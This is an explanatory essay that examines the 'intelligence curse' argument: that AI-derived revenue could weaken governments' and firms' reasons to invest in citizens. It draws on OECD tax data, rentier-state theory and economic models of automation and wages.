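# The intelligence curse: would AI-driven growth weaken governments' reasons to invest in their citizens?

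## What the claim says and where it came from

The intelligence curse is the claim that states and firms that depend on income from artificial intelligence (AI) would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Governments in rich countries now get most of their money, directly or indirectly, from people who work, so spending on health and education brings them more revenue. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, that return would disappear, and governments might cut much of the spending. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the argument and developed it most fully in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They model it on oil states whose rulers can leave the population poor because the government's money comes from oil.

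Investment in people covers schooling, health care, infrastructure, courts, policing and income support. Drago and Laine list most of these and add free speech, competitive markets and help for small firms, arguing that all of them make citizens more productive and therefore more taxable. Human capital is the economists' term for the skills and health that make people more productive. Income support is harder to explain this way. Unemployment benefits may support workers until their next job, but pensions go mostly to people who will never again pay much tax on wages, and rich countries still provide them. Drago and Laine can account for this because they give a second reason why governments look after people, which is that citizens can vote a government out or threaten it in other ways. The argument depends partly on how much of today's spending is motivated by revenue and how much by that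 kind of power.

The claim is also conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people. Drago and Laine start from the definition used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That definition leaves out cost, which matters because an accountant will stay employed and keep paying tax if an AI system does the job better but costs ten times as much to run.

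### Where governments get their money now

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes the standard comparison of countries' tax revenues. According to its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), taxes came to 34.1% of national output in the average member country in 2024, the highest average on record. The latest breakdown by type of tax is for 2023.

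| Share of tax revenue, 2023 | OECD average | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% | 22.2% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% | 28.8% |
| Taxes on consumption | 31.3% | 16.6% | 23.0% |
| Taxes on property | 5.1% | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Other | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Personal income tax and social security contributions together bring in almost half of the average country's tax revenue. People pay income tax on dividends, rents and pensions as well as wages. For *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries* (2025), 29 governments estimated how much of their personal income tax came from employees' pay. It was the largest source in all 29, supplying more than 80% of the total in nine countries, 60 to 80% in fifteen and 40 to 60% in the other five. Consumption taxes also depend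 indirectly on wages, because most households spend what they earn. The dependence on wages has grown slightly, as personal income tax's share of total revenue rose by 1.6 percentage points between 2011 and 2023.

These figures depend on the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. In rich countries it is usually between half and two-thirds, depending partly on how statisticians treat the self-employed, whose income mixes wages with profit. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, software, land and patents. The OECD lists labour's declining share of income among the long-run changes that affect personal income tax. A falling labour share shrinks the base that governments tax most heavily and enlarges one that they tax more lightly, so it does not by itself give them a new source of money. In 2023, corporate income tax raised 3.8%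 of national output in the average OECD country, while personal income tax and social contributions together raised 17.0%. A state with a falling labour share could therefore end up short of money, which is a different problem from the one Drago and Laine describe.

### The oil-state analogy

Their comparison depends on the concept of economic rent, which is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs ten dollars to find and lift, including a normal return for the driller, and sells for seventy. The other sixty dollars are rent, and whoever controls the well collects them whether or not local people can read.

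In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used the term "rentier state" for countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book on the Arab oil states, *The Rentier State*. As the term is now used, a rentier state is funded mainly by rents, usually paid by foreigners, rather than by taxes on its people's work. Few people take part in producing the rent. The government receives it and decides who gets a share, so it depends less on taxpayers and has less need to bargain with them.

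The resource curse is the broader hypothesis that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse government, growth or living standards than comparable countries. Researchers still dispute how strong the tendency is and whether it holds in general. They also propose several causes, some of which have no counterpart in the AI argument. For example, oil exports can push up a country's currency and so harm its other exporters, whatever the government's motives. Drago and Laine borrow the political explanation, that the source of a government's money shapes how it treats people. Their argument doesn't require AI to slow growth, and they expect an automated economy to be enormously productive.

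Even within its political branch, the theory makes two conflicting predictions, and Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on the difference. Writers in the tradition of Beblawi and Luciani expected oil-rich rulers to buy off their populations with generous welfare. A later group, working with formal models of politics, expected rulers to neglect their populations. The older rentier theory alone therefore predicts a public that is comfortable and politically weak. The harsher form of the intelligence curse takes the later group's prediction as the default.

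Drago and Laine are also somewhat loose about which countries count. They name Norway, alongside Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, as a state that derives most of its earnings from resources. Yet they put oil at about 30% of state revenue in Norway, against 75% in Saudi Arabia, and give about a third for mining in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of those three, only Saudi Arabia meets a definition that says "mainly". The table above supports this for Norway, which draws 45% of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions, not far below the OECD average.

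### How the idea took shape

The idea that governments care for people because they need them is older than the current AI boom. In *Homo Deus* (English edition 2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that twentieth-century states looked after the masses partly because they needed healthy soldiers and workers. He warned that political systems might stop attaching much value to people if machines ended their economic and military usefulness. In 2021, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that widespread automation would probably undo the economic conditions in which democracy had spread.

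The comparison with oil also came before Drago and Laine. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made it in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a newsletter letter from about 2023. Ng described a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract oil, spends the proceeds on security forces, and so has little reason to help the population thrive. He feared that if AI left many people unable to contribute economic value, the incentive to take care of them would wane, particularly in less democratic countries. His few paragraphs contain most of the later argument, along with a qualification about democracy that later versions sometimes omit.

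Laine published the essay "Capital, AGI, and human ambition" on 28 December 2024; it also circulated as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Laine argued that the interests of states and their people have been unusually well aligned since the industrial revolution, because a strong state needed skilled workers and prosperous consumers, and that AI able to replace human labour would end that alignment. The essay drew attention quickly, but was often read as being about the gap between rich and poor. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, introduced it as an essay on wealth inequality. Laine later added a note at the top saying that this was the wrong emphasis, and that the main point was society's weaker incentive to care about humans at all.

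Laine did not predict destitution. Laine thought governments with sufficiently strong AI could afford a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and that the greater danger was a frozen society in which nobody without capital could change anything. *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago's essay of January 2025, supplied the name and the comparison with oil states. It was much bleaker, predicting that by default a few players would become extraordinarily rich and everyone else would be poor. The joint series of April 2025 reworked both essays and added a programme of remedies and an account of how firms would shed staff. It also softened Drago's claim that rentier states end in abject poverty for all but a few, changing "in most cases" to "in many cases". That change is sensible, but it means the argument needs an explanation for the rentier states that turn out differently.

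The idea has since spread beyond the blogs where it began. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded *The Intelligence Curse (Sections 1-3)* for an audio series of its course readings. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a long-standing critic of social media companies, has used the phrase on podcasts with large audiences. According to Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of an interview from April 2026, Harris warned that as governments draw more revenue from AI than from people, leaders may lose their incentive to pay for public goods such as health care.

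The most prominent statement of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, which would collect some of the income in question. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI published in January 2026, Amodei writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose that economic leverage, he writes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". He credits the idea to others, without naming them, and worries that the process has already begun.

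The passage expresses concern but offers no new evidence. Its mechanism also differs a little from Drago and Laine's. Amodei has in mind a small group so rich that it effectively controls government policy, while everyone else lacks the leverage to push back. In Drago and Laine's account, the government neglects people because educating them no longer brings it a return, even if billionaires haven't captured it. The two could easily occur together, but a remedy for one, such as limits on political donations, might do little about the other.

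All these writers assume that people stay in charge of AI and that a recognisable economy and state survive, but this is contested. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first developer of superhuman AI to dominate all rivals, and another expects humanity to lose control of it. The intelligence curse fits best with the third, the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work and wealth and power concentrate, while humans remain in the economy at least as owners and consumers.

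### What "AI-driven growth" can mean

People who say AI is driving the economy may mean its share of growth, of total income or of public revenue. These shares can differ by a factor of fifty or more, and the intelligence curse argument depends on AI's share of public revenue.

If an economy with an income of 100 grows by 3% in a year and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI's share of growth is 50%. Its share of total income, if it started from nothing, is 1.5 out of 103, or about 1.5%. If the government collects a fifth of that 1.5 in tax, and all its taxes together come to 34% of income, AI supplies less than 1% of public revenue. Amodei's observation that AI data centres already account for a substantial fraction of US economic growth is therefore about growth only, not total income or revenue. Much of that growth is spending on construction and equipment, and the electricians and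 engineers who do the work pay income tax, so for now a building boom makes a treasury more dependent on workers.

Amodei also imagines AI companies, chipmakers and firms selling AI applications together taking in about $3 trillion a year. Even if all of it were profit taxable in the United States at the federal corporate rate of 21%, it would yield about $630 billion, or about 8% of what American governments now collect at all levels. This leaves out profits at other companies that replaced their staff with AI, which Drago and Laine also count. Still, a government could come to rely mainly on AI income only if that income grew far larger, tax rates on it rose, or revenue from wages collapsed.

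Drago and Laine recognise that public revenue matters and propose a test: the curse is taking hold when the make-up of a country's revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Congo than like the OECD average. This test can mislead, because a large corporate tax share can reflect weak taxation of households, or profits earned in other countries, as easily as a rent that has made workers unnecessary. Corporate income tax supplied 32.4% of Colombia's tax revenue in 2023, a larger share than in Norway, partly because personal income tax supplied just 7.0%. It supplied 21.5% in Ireland, where multinational companies book large profits.

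A large AI share of revenue would not by itself remove a government's financial incentive to invest in its citizens either. If half of a government's revenue came from AI but schooling still raised wages, each additional graduate would still bring in more tax, so the government would still gain financially by building schools. That incentive would disappear only if people's work stopped yielding much taxable income. Revenue from AI would then let the government keep operating without the tax it used to collect on that work.

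## The argument step by step

Drago and Laine spread their reasoning over several essays. It comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments and firms invest in people for two reasons: people bring them money, and people can affect their hold on power.
2. Once AI does most work better and more cheaply, investing in people stops bringing in money.
3. Governments and firms can live on income from AI instead.
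4. AI also makes it harder for people to threaten whoever is in power.
5. States that go on spending generously on their people lose ground to states that don't.
6. So governments and firms will invest much less in people.

### Why governments and firms invest in people

Drago and Laine start from the claim that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". Their account of history is less absolute, and gives three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the liberal ideas of the Enlightenment, the wealth and technology that made help affordable, and the incentives of states competing with one another. They expect AI to reverse only the incentives. It would add to wealth and technology, and they call its effect on ideas complicated.

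If governments fund part of today's schooling and health care out of moral conviction, that part could survive, and it would become easier to afford. A school system that takes 10% of a government's budget would take 1% if AI income made the budget ten times as large and the schools cost the same. Governments might then keep funding schools even if their moral motive were weak.

Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but they expect incentives to reshape them in the long run. They rely on the historian Ian Morris, who argued in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that a society's values follow from how it produces things. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical, and industrial societies later became freer because they needed educated workers and prosperous consumers. These changes took generations or longer, so they are poor evidence that governments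 would cut services soon after AGI arrived.

The argument also applies to firms. Silicon Valley companies have given their programmers free meals and done their laundry because programmers could leave for a rival. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Firms would first stop hiring juniors and then lay off people at steadily higher ranks. A few might end up with no staff at all, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative stage. Firms face fewer restraints than governments because employees usually can't vote out the board. Employees can strike or resign, but those threats work only while the firm needs them.

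### A school place as an investment

A school place shows how the financial motive works. Suppose the place costs the state 100,000 and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by 400,000, both in today's money. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 120,000, a profit of 20,000. If AI cuts the earnings gain to 100,000, the state gets back 30,000, a loss of 70,000.

The state breaks even when the earnings gain is about 333,000, but the place can still be worth having at smaller gains. If it raises earnings by 200,000, the pupil keeps 140,000 after tax, which is more than the place cost, but the state collects only 60,000. A government interested only in revenue would close the school, and the pupils' families would have good reason to vote against it. AI could therefore remove the financial motive without making education useless. Over a wide range of earnings gains, schooling would still be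 worth its cost to the country but would lose the treasury money, so its survival would depend on the families' political power.

A large AI share of revenue doesn't remove the incentive by itself, because the incentive depends on the return to the next unit of spending. If the earnings gain in the example is again 400,000 and the government collects ten times as much from AI as from wages, the school place still costs 100,000 and brings back 120,000.

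AI income could still affect the decision indirectly. A government that no longer needed to tax wages might lower the rate to 10%, and the same school place would then bring back only 40,000. A government that couldn't borrow might build power stations for data centres first if 100,000 spent on them brought in 150,000. Drago and Laine expect something like this, since they think the best returns will come from helping AI companies build better models. A very rich government might not bother about an extra 20,000. Each of these effects is plausible but needs its own evidence.

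Drago and Laine often treat the lost return and the new income as one thing. They write that an oil state's citizens could do work worth taxing, but that the state has no reason to develop them into taxpayers. On the figures above, it does have a reason, because schooling is worth 20,000 per pupil to the state. If an oil state still doesn't build such schools, there must be another explanation. Its officials may be unable to collect the tax, or its ruler may not expect to last long enough to benefit or may fear an educated public. Eibl and Hertog include this last motive, noting that rulers may not want the modernising effects of welfare.

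Expectations also matter, because a child who starts school in 2026 will probably be working into the 2080s. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when firms and individuals stop building skills that they expect AI to replace. A treasury could reason the same way. If it sees a 25% chance that the earnings gain will be 100,000 instead of 400,000, the average gain is 325,000 and the expected tax is 97,500, slightly less than the school place costs. The government would then no longer expect the place to pay for itself, even though it still thinks AI will probably leave wages alone. These numbers are invented and start close to the break-even point. A place with a much larger initial surplus would still be expected to pay for itself under much more doubt.

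### What else citizens supply

Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper appeared a few months before Drago and Laine's joint series, point out that a state depends on its people for its security forces and legal system as well as tax revenue. They argue that people keep institutions working in their interest partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the institutions can't run without human labour and judgement. They suspect that most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

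They agree with Drago and Laine on taxes and also use the rentier state as their example, but they give a more detailed account of the security forces. A government whose soldiers and police come from the population can't treat that population too badly, because they may overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop a protest before it began.

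The legal system depends on people in a similar way. Legislators write the laws, judges interpret them, and officials use discretion in applying them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if AI systems took over much of this work, the law could become so complicated that citizens couldn't use it to defend themselves. This could happen even in a country where wages held up, because it doesn't depend on the government losing its return on investing in citizens.

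The two accounts also differ on who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect humans to control the powerful organisations, "at least for a while". Kulveit and colleagues think that politicians and executives could lose control along with everyone else, as they come to depend on AI systems for advice, drafting and decisions. In the milder future they describe, people might live comfortably on capital income or state payments but have little influence over anything. A generous welfare state would therefore be consistent with their account, but it would count directly against a prediction that investment in people will fall.

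Proponents also worry about the welfare state. If citizens live on government payments and the government gets its revenue from AI, the government has economic leverage over citizens, who have none over it. Redistribution would then solve the income problem by making everyone more dependent on the state's goodwill. This concern is reasonable, but pensioners are already in a similar position, and in democracies they have defended their payments quite successfully by voting.

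### Whether AI weakens the threat from below

Some autocrats have built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine don't expect fear of revolt to help citizens much after AGI. A ruler who makes concessions under pressure can return to repression later. They also expect AI to increase what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power, the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions. Better surveillance would reveal nearly all serious threats, and cheap autonomous drones might put down an armed uprising.

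They cite Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, on the stronger state. That paper warns of both a "despotic Leviathan", a state with overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its legitimacy. The second danger doesn't fit the intelligence curse well, because a government too weak to collect taxes from AI companies might fail to fund schools whatever its incentives were.

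Drago and Laine are less certain about force elsewhere in the series. They think control over an automated army would be more centralised, because fewer people would have to go along with an order, but also tighter, because software could enforce permissions that now rest on custom. They can't say whether this would make coups easier or harder. They also accept that a revolutionary with cheap drones might defeat an existing army, though they doubt anything good would follow. So their claim that AI favours governments over the governed is a guess about military technology, and they offer little evidence for it.

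Surveillance and drones don't take away anyone's vote, either. An unemployed citizen's ballot counts as much as an employed one's, so the argument needs a further step to apply to democracies. Drago and Laine suggest that citizens can remove their leaders because leaders can't have an economy or an army without citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government would lose less by withdrawing civil liberties once citizens contributed less. Both points imply a weaker penalty for attacking democracy, but they don't explain who would attack it or why they would succeed. Drago and Laine also think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, which implies that votes can still have some effect after AGI.

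### Why the effect might be stronger than oil's

Even a rich oil state needs some of its people to pump the oil, staff the ministries and guard the palace. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace workers, soldiers and officials, so that rulers no longer need the cooperation of any group of ordinary people. This is their most important reason for expecting AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because every government so far has needed some of its people. It also depends on the largest technical advances, since replacing soldiers and police would take capable robots as well as software.

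Their next reason is that AI doesn't run out. Oil fields run dry and customers may switch to other fuels, which gives an oil state some reason to prepare its people for other work. Drago and Laine cite Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan to diversify the economy, and connect it with the kingdom's attempts to reform its treatment of women. They think a government living on AI would feel much less of this pressure. Their last reason is that AI keeps improving, while a barrel of oil is as useful one year as the next.

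However, a technology that lasts forever doesn't guarantee a government lasting income. Competition could push down the price of AI services, or the companies could move their profits abroad, so a prudent government would want another source of income. Continued improvement in AI is a reason to expect the curse to spread from one occupation to the next, but once AI did all the work, further progress couldn't lower the return to schooling any more.

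### Competition between states

Drago and Laine argue that if a government chose to look after its people at a loss, its rivals could overtake it. A basic income, for example, would be funded largely by taxes on AI companies, and a state that paid one could fall behind.

They borrow a model from *Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in *International Studies Quarterly* (2024). As Drago and Laine describe it, every way of organising a society offers some level of welfare and some level of competitiveness against other states, and only sufficiently competitive societies survive. A new technology makes new kinds of society possible. Welfare tends to rise if the most competitive of these treat people well, but if they treat people badly, they raise the standard of competitiveness that every other state has to meet.

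Suppose today's best society scores 8 for welfare and 8 for competitiveness, and a state needs a competitiveness score of 7 to survive. A new technology makes two more societies possible, one scoring 9 on both measures and a harsher one scoring 3 for welfare and 12 for competitiveness. Once some state adopts the harsher one, survival might require a competitiveness score of 11. The society scoring 9 on both would then be unable to survive, even though it is better than today's on both measures.

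Drago and Laine repeat the article's example of bronze and iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield and held power. Ironworking later let states arm large infantry forces. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

The model proves that competition can make people worse off even when a technology has made better societies possible. Whether this would happen with AI depends on how much strength a state loses by caring for its people. For example, two economies might start out the same size. One reinvests 30% of its income in AI and grows by 15% a year, while the other reinvests 20%, pays the remaining 10% to its citizens, and grows by 10% a year. After ten years the second economy is only 64% as large as the first. But if it pays its citizens by taxing money that rich people would have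 spent on luxuries, it can also reinvest 30% and needn't fall behind. The gap would also be smaller if growth depended mainly on chips or electricity that extra money couldn't quickly buy.

*Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) found that, over two hundred years, countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It also found that governments' policies to promote adoption were related to worries about international competition. This supports the idea that rivalry will push governments to adopt AI quickly. It doesn't show that states lose ground to rivals by being generous to their citizens, and by Drago and Laine's own account, states came to care more about their people during the same period.

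They also consider three ways in which AI might end the competition. Abundance could make it less harsh, but they point out that geopolitical tensions have risen at a time of record wealth. One country or company could dominate all the others, but then nobody could correct a corrupt ruler. AI could also help countries cooperate, and they would welcome this but expect it to come too late. Their reply about abundance is the weakest of the three, because even if rivalry never ends, a state that can defend itself with a small part of a vast income could choose to spend the rest on its people.

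### The revenue test

Drago and Laine's test for whether the curse has begun compares the resource shares of revenue in Norway, Saudi Arabia and the Congo with the 11.5% that corporate taxes supplied in the average OECD country in 2022. The two measures are not equivalent, because resource revenue is income from an industry and can include royalties and the profits of state-owned companies, while corporate tax is one type of tax. A more serious problem is that the corporate share could rise either because company taxes grew or because other taxes fell. For every $100 of tax the average OECD government collected, $11.50 came from companies and $88.50 from everything else. The company share would reach 30%, roughly oil's share in Norway, if company taxes rose to about $38 and nothing else changed, or if they stayed at $11.50 and all other taxes fell to about $27. In the first case the government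 is much richer, and every school place that used to pay for itself still does. In the second it has lost more than 60% of its revenue.

A better test would measure the return directly, as the extra tax a government can expect from one more graduate or healthy worker. Multiplying the gap between graduates' pay and other people's by the tax rate gives a rough estimate. If that figure fell steadily while revenue from AI rose, the financial part of the argument would be coming true.

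### Teachers and customers

Drago and Laine answer two common objections. One is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. They accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but reply that governments would have no incentive to fund the schools. This is correct for state schools, where the government pays the teacher and the parents' preference doesn't create a job unless they can pay for it themselves or make the government pay.

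But the reply assumes that people's work has already lost its value, which is the point in dispute. If enough people want human teachers, nurses and musicians and have the money to hire them, those workers will earn taxable wages, and training them will still bring the state a return. The money could come from shares in AI companies as easily as from a salary. The reply doesn't settle how large this part of the economy would be, which depends on wages and spending.

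The other objection is that companies need customers, so they can't let everyone become poor. Drago and Laine answer that states, companies and very rich people have goals of their own, such as controlling territory, colonising Mars or staying in power, and that the economy could serve those goals. Land, energy and computing power would keep their value, while cafe chains and marketing firms would gradually disappear. In the extreme case, much of the economy would run without human consumers.

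They are right about the individual firm. A shop that gives a customer 100 to spend on goods that cost it 60 ends up 60 poorer, however much it needs customers. Total demand doesn't have to collapse either, because the people who own the AI can spend or invest whatever workers no longer earn. But the change would be enormous, since Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US national output, and a great many companies depend on it. The owners of those companies are powerful too, and if ordinary people's incomes collapsed, they would have good reason to lobby for government payments to their customers. The reply therefore refutes the claim that an economy without mass consumption is impossible, but it doesn't show that powerful people would all want one.

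### Which premises are economic and which are political

The conclusion follows only if both motives for investment fail. If people's work lost its value but governments still had to win elections, they could use income from AI to pay for schools and pensions that no longer brought in tax. If governments no longer feared the public but still profited from educated workers, they would keep the schools open for the revenue. The premises therefore need different kinds of evidence.

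| Claim | Kind | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| People's work stops bringing in money | Economic | Wages and employment in jobs that AI can do, and the extra pay that education brings |
| Income from AI replaces taxes on work | Economic, but governments must choose to tax it | AI companies' profits, where they report them, and the tax they pay |
| Governments invest in people for revenue | Political | What governments do when they receive windfalls, and why states first built schools |
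| Governments invest in people to keep power | Political | Spending after the vote spread to new groups, and under rulers who feared revolt |
| AI weakens the public's threat to rulers | Political and military | The effects of surveillance on protest, and of autonomous weapons on revolts |
| Generous states lose ground to rivals | Both | The growth and security of countries with large welfare states |

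Oil states provide evidence on the political claims, because their governments have had a large income that didn't depend on most people's work. But their citizens could still do work that others would pay for, so these states provide much less evidence on the economic claim at the centre of the argument.

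## Whether human work would lose its value

No country has had an economy in which machines could do nearly all the work, so the evidence on this premise comes mostly from growth theory. The theory helps distinguish labour's share of national income, the wages people earn, and the extra pay that education brings, which can move in different directions. The extra pay should matter most to a treasury deciding whether a school will pay for itself, but growth models tend to deal with the other two.

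### Substitutes and complements

AI and workers are complements if cheaper AI makes workers more valuable, and substitutes if firms can use AI in place of workers. Suppose a medical treatment takes an AI diagnosis and an hour with a nurse. If diagnoses become almost free and nobody can automate the nurse's work, nearly all of what patients pay goes to the nurse. If a robot can do that work too, the nurse has to compete with it on price.

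Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If it is below one, adding machines lowers the share of income that goes to machine owners, because the return on each machine falls faster than the number of machines grows. If it is above one, the owners' share rises. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcast host, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Trammell and Patel accept that this was true in the past, but expect advanced AI and robots to push the elasticity above one.

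Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, divide the transition to full automation into stages. While AI is only a tool for human thinking, its share of national income shrinks towards zero as it becomes plentiful, because human work is the scarcer input. A government could hardly fund itself from AI income then. Later, AI does some essential tasks alone while others still need people, and only in the final stage can it do them all. People might therefore earn extremely high pay just before full automation, and could lose it when AI takes over the last few tasks.

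### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models what happens in that final stage in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that a finite amount of computing capacity, or "compute", is enough to do any kind of work, and that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, compute includes the energy to run machines.

Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy, food, logistics and national security are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts are probably supplementary. If a bottleneck task were left entirely to people, its output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and the price of that output would rise until it was worth using compute to produce more. So AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck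 work, sometimes alongside people, though some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

Compute then sets a ceiling on wages. Suppose that doing an hour of a bookkeeper's work with AI takes compute that could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods. No firm will pay the bookkeeper more than $40 an hour, because using compute would be cheaper. But competition will push the wage up to about $40, because hiring the bookkeeper frees that compute for other uses. The wage therefore stays above zero even though AI can do the whole job. People in supplementary jobs that AI hasn't taken over earn less than the ceiling for their work, because firms would automate those jobs if wages rose above it.

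In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, national output is Y = A(Q + H). Q is the machines' compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone who works, and A is the output per unit of compute. Workers earn A × H in total, so labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). H stays roughly constant while Q keeps growing, so labour's share tends to zero even though wages do not fall.

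Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. At the higher figure, eight billion people have a combined capacity of about 10<sup>28</sup>, which is tiny beside the 10<sup>54</sup> that computers might reach in the very long run. But Restrepo puts today's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>, so their capacity would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times to match all those brains. Brain operations are a crude guide to how much compute a job needs, but the labour share could still take quite a while to approach zero.

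Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they once earned. If that were more than they add to output in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But in a competitive economy, work is already arranged in the most productive way, so together they must earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they did before AGI.

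The proof is about workers' total pay, so it allows a bookkeeper's pay to halve if an electrician's rises enough. It also starts from an economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that workers might not gain from automating the rest. Workers could lose because, in Restrepo's account of the transition, those whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a premium for being scarce, which disappears when AI takes over the last of those tasks. The proof also assumes that workers are paid what they contribute, but Thompson and colleagues add that owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to prevent this.

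### Labour's share and the level of wages

Suppose wages stay at 50 while income from AI rises from 50 to 950. Labour's share of income drops from 50% to 5%, although workers as a group earn as much as before. If wages are taxed at 30% and AI income at 10%, the wage tax still brings in 15, while the tax on AI income brings in 95 instead of 5. The wage tax therefore falls from 75% of revenue to about 14%.

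This country is severely affected by the intelligence curse, according to Drago and Laine's revenue test. Yet schooling that raised all wages by a tenth would still bring in an extra 1.5 in revenue, and it needn't cost more than before, because teachers' pay hasn't risen.

The falling share probably matters more for politics. The owners of AI used to keep 45 after tax, a little over twice the government's revenue. They now keep 855, nearly eight times its revenue. Amodei's worry about a group rich enough to control policy could therefore come true even if wages don't fall.

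### Why employers might keep hiring people

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), argue that people who predict a collapse in demand for human labour have skipped over some complicated economics. People may remain better than AI at some tasks. If so, spending on those tasks could make up a growing share of the economy, though the incentive to automate them would grow too. Customers may also simply prefer to have a human do the work, and might pay more for that as they get richer.

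Sport is the clearest case of human work that would keep its value, because it is unclear what it would mean for compute to replace an athlete. Thompson and colleagues also note that as people's incomes rise, they spend a larger share on health care, entertainment and education, where a human presence may matter. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse superhuman medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it. Most parents surely would not, but they might also want a human nurse present.

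Labour's share of income would depend on the size of this demand. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only other people could provide, wages in the example above would be 100, double their old level, and labour's share could never fall below 10%. If they would pay only a limited premium for a human, however rich they became, the share would still tend to zero. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and today's spending is a poor guide because few customers have had a good machine alternative to a nurse or a teacher.

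Comparative advantage could keep people employed even if AI were better at everything. Suppose a server can do research worth $1,000 an hour, or the clerical work of 20 people. Moving it to clerical work gives up $50 of research an hour for each person it replaces, so an employer would pay a clerk up to $50 an hour. If better AI made the research worth $2,000, the limit would rise to $100. Goldstein and Salib therefore say wages tend to rise as AI becomes more superhuman. They accept that the effect weakens if valuable work for AI runs out. If the next server could earn only $100 an hour, the limit would fall to $5. Explaining a task to a person might also come to cost more than their help was worth.

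Comparative advantage guarantees that people can earn something, but not necessarily enough to live on. A clerk might earn $50,000 a year and spend $15,000 of it on things that depend on land and energy, such as food, housing and heating. If data centres and robot factories bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, the same things would cost $75,000. Goldstein and Salib accept that their argument reverses when AI is short of the same inputs that people need to live. Restrepo's proof also fails then, because the imaginary zone without AGI would have to compete for those inputs too. Restrepo points out that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, which would benefit people who own land.

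There is little sign of such a squeeze so far. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at around 5%, see no rebound, and note that pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre. They presume the share would approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but think it could stay low for a long time before that.

### Whether labour's share would really reach zero

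Trammell and Patel, like Restrepo, expect nearly all income to go to the owners of capital under full automation. By that they mean that machines can make every good and service or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. They say people might still work, possibly for very high wages. Their essay is about inequality and doesn't forecast poverty, though people sometimes read it that way.

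They also explain why inventors couldn't protect labour forever by focusing on technology that helps workers. If the economy keeps growing and labour keeps a fixed share of income, wages must grow without limit. Wages will eventually exceed the fixed cost of a machine that can do the same work, and firms will build the machine.

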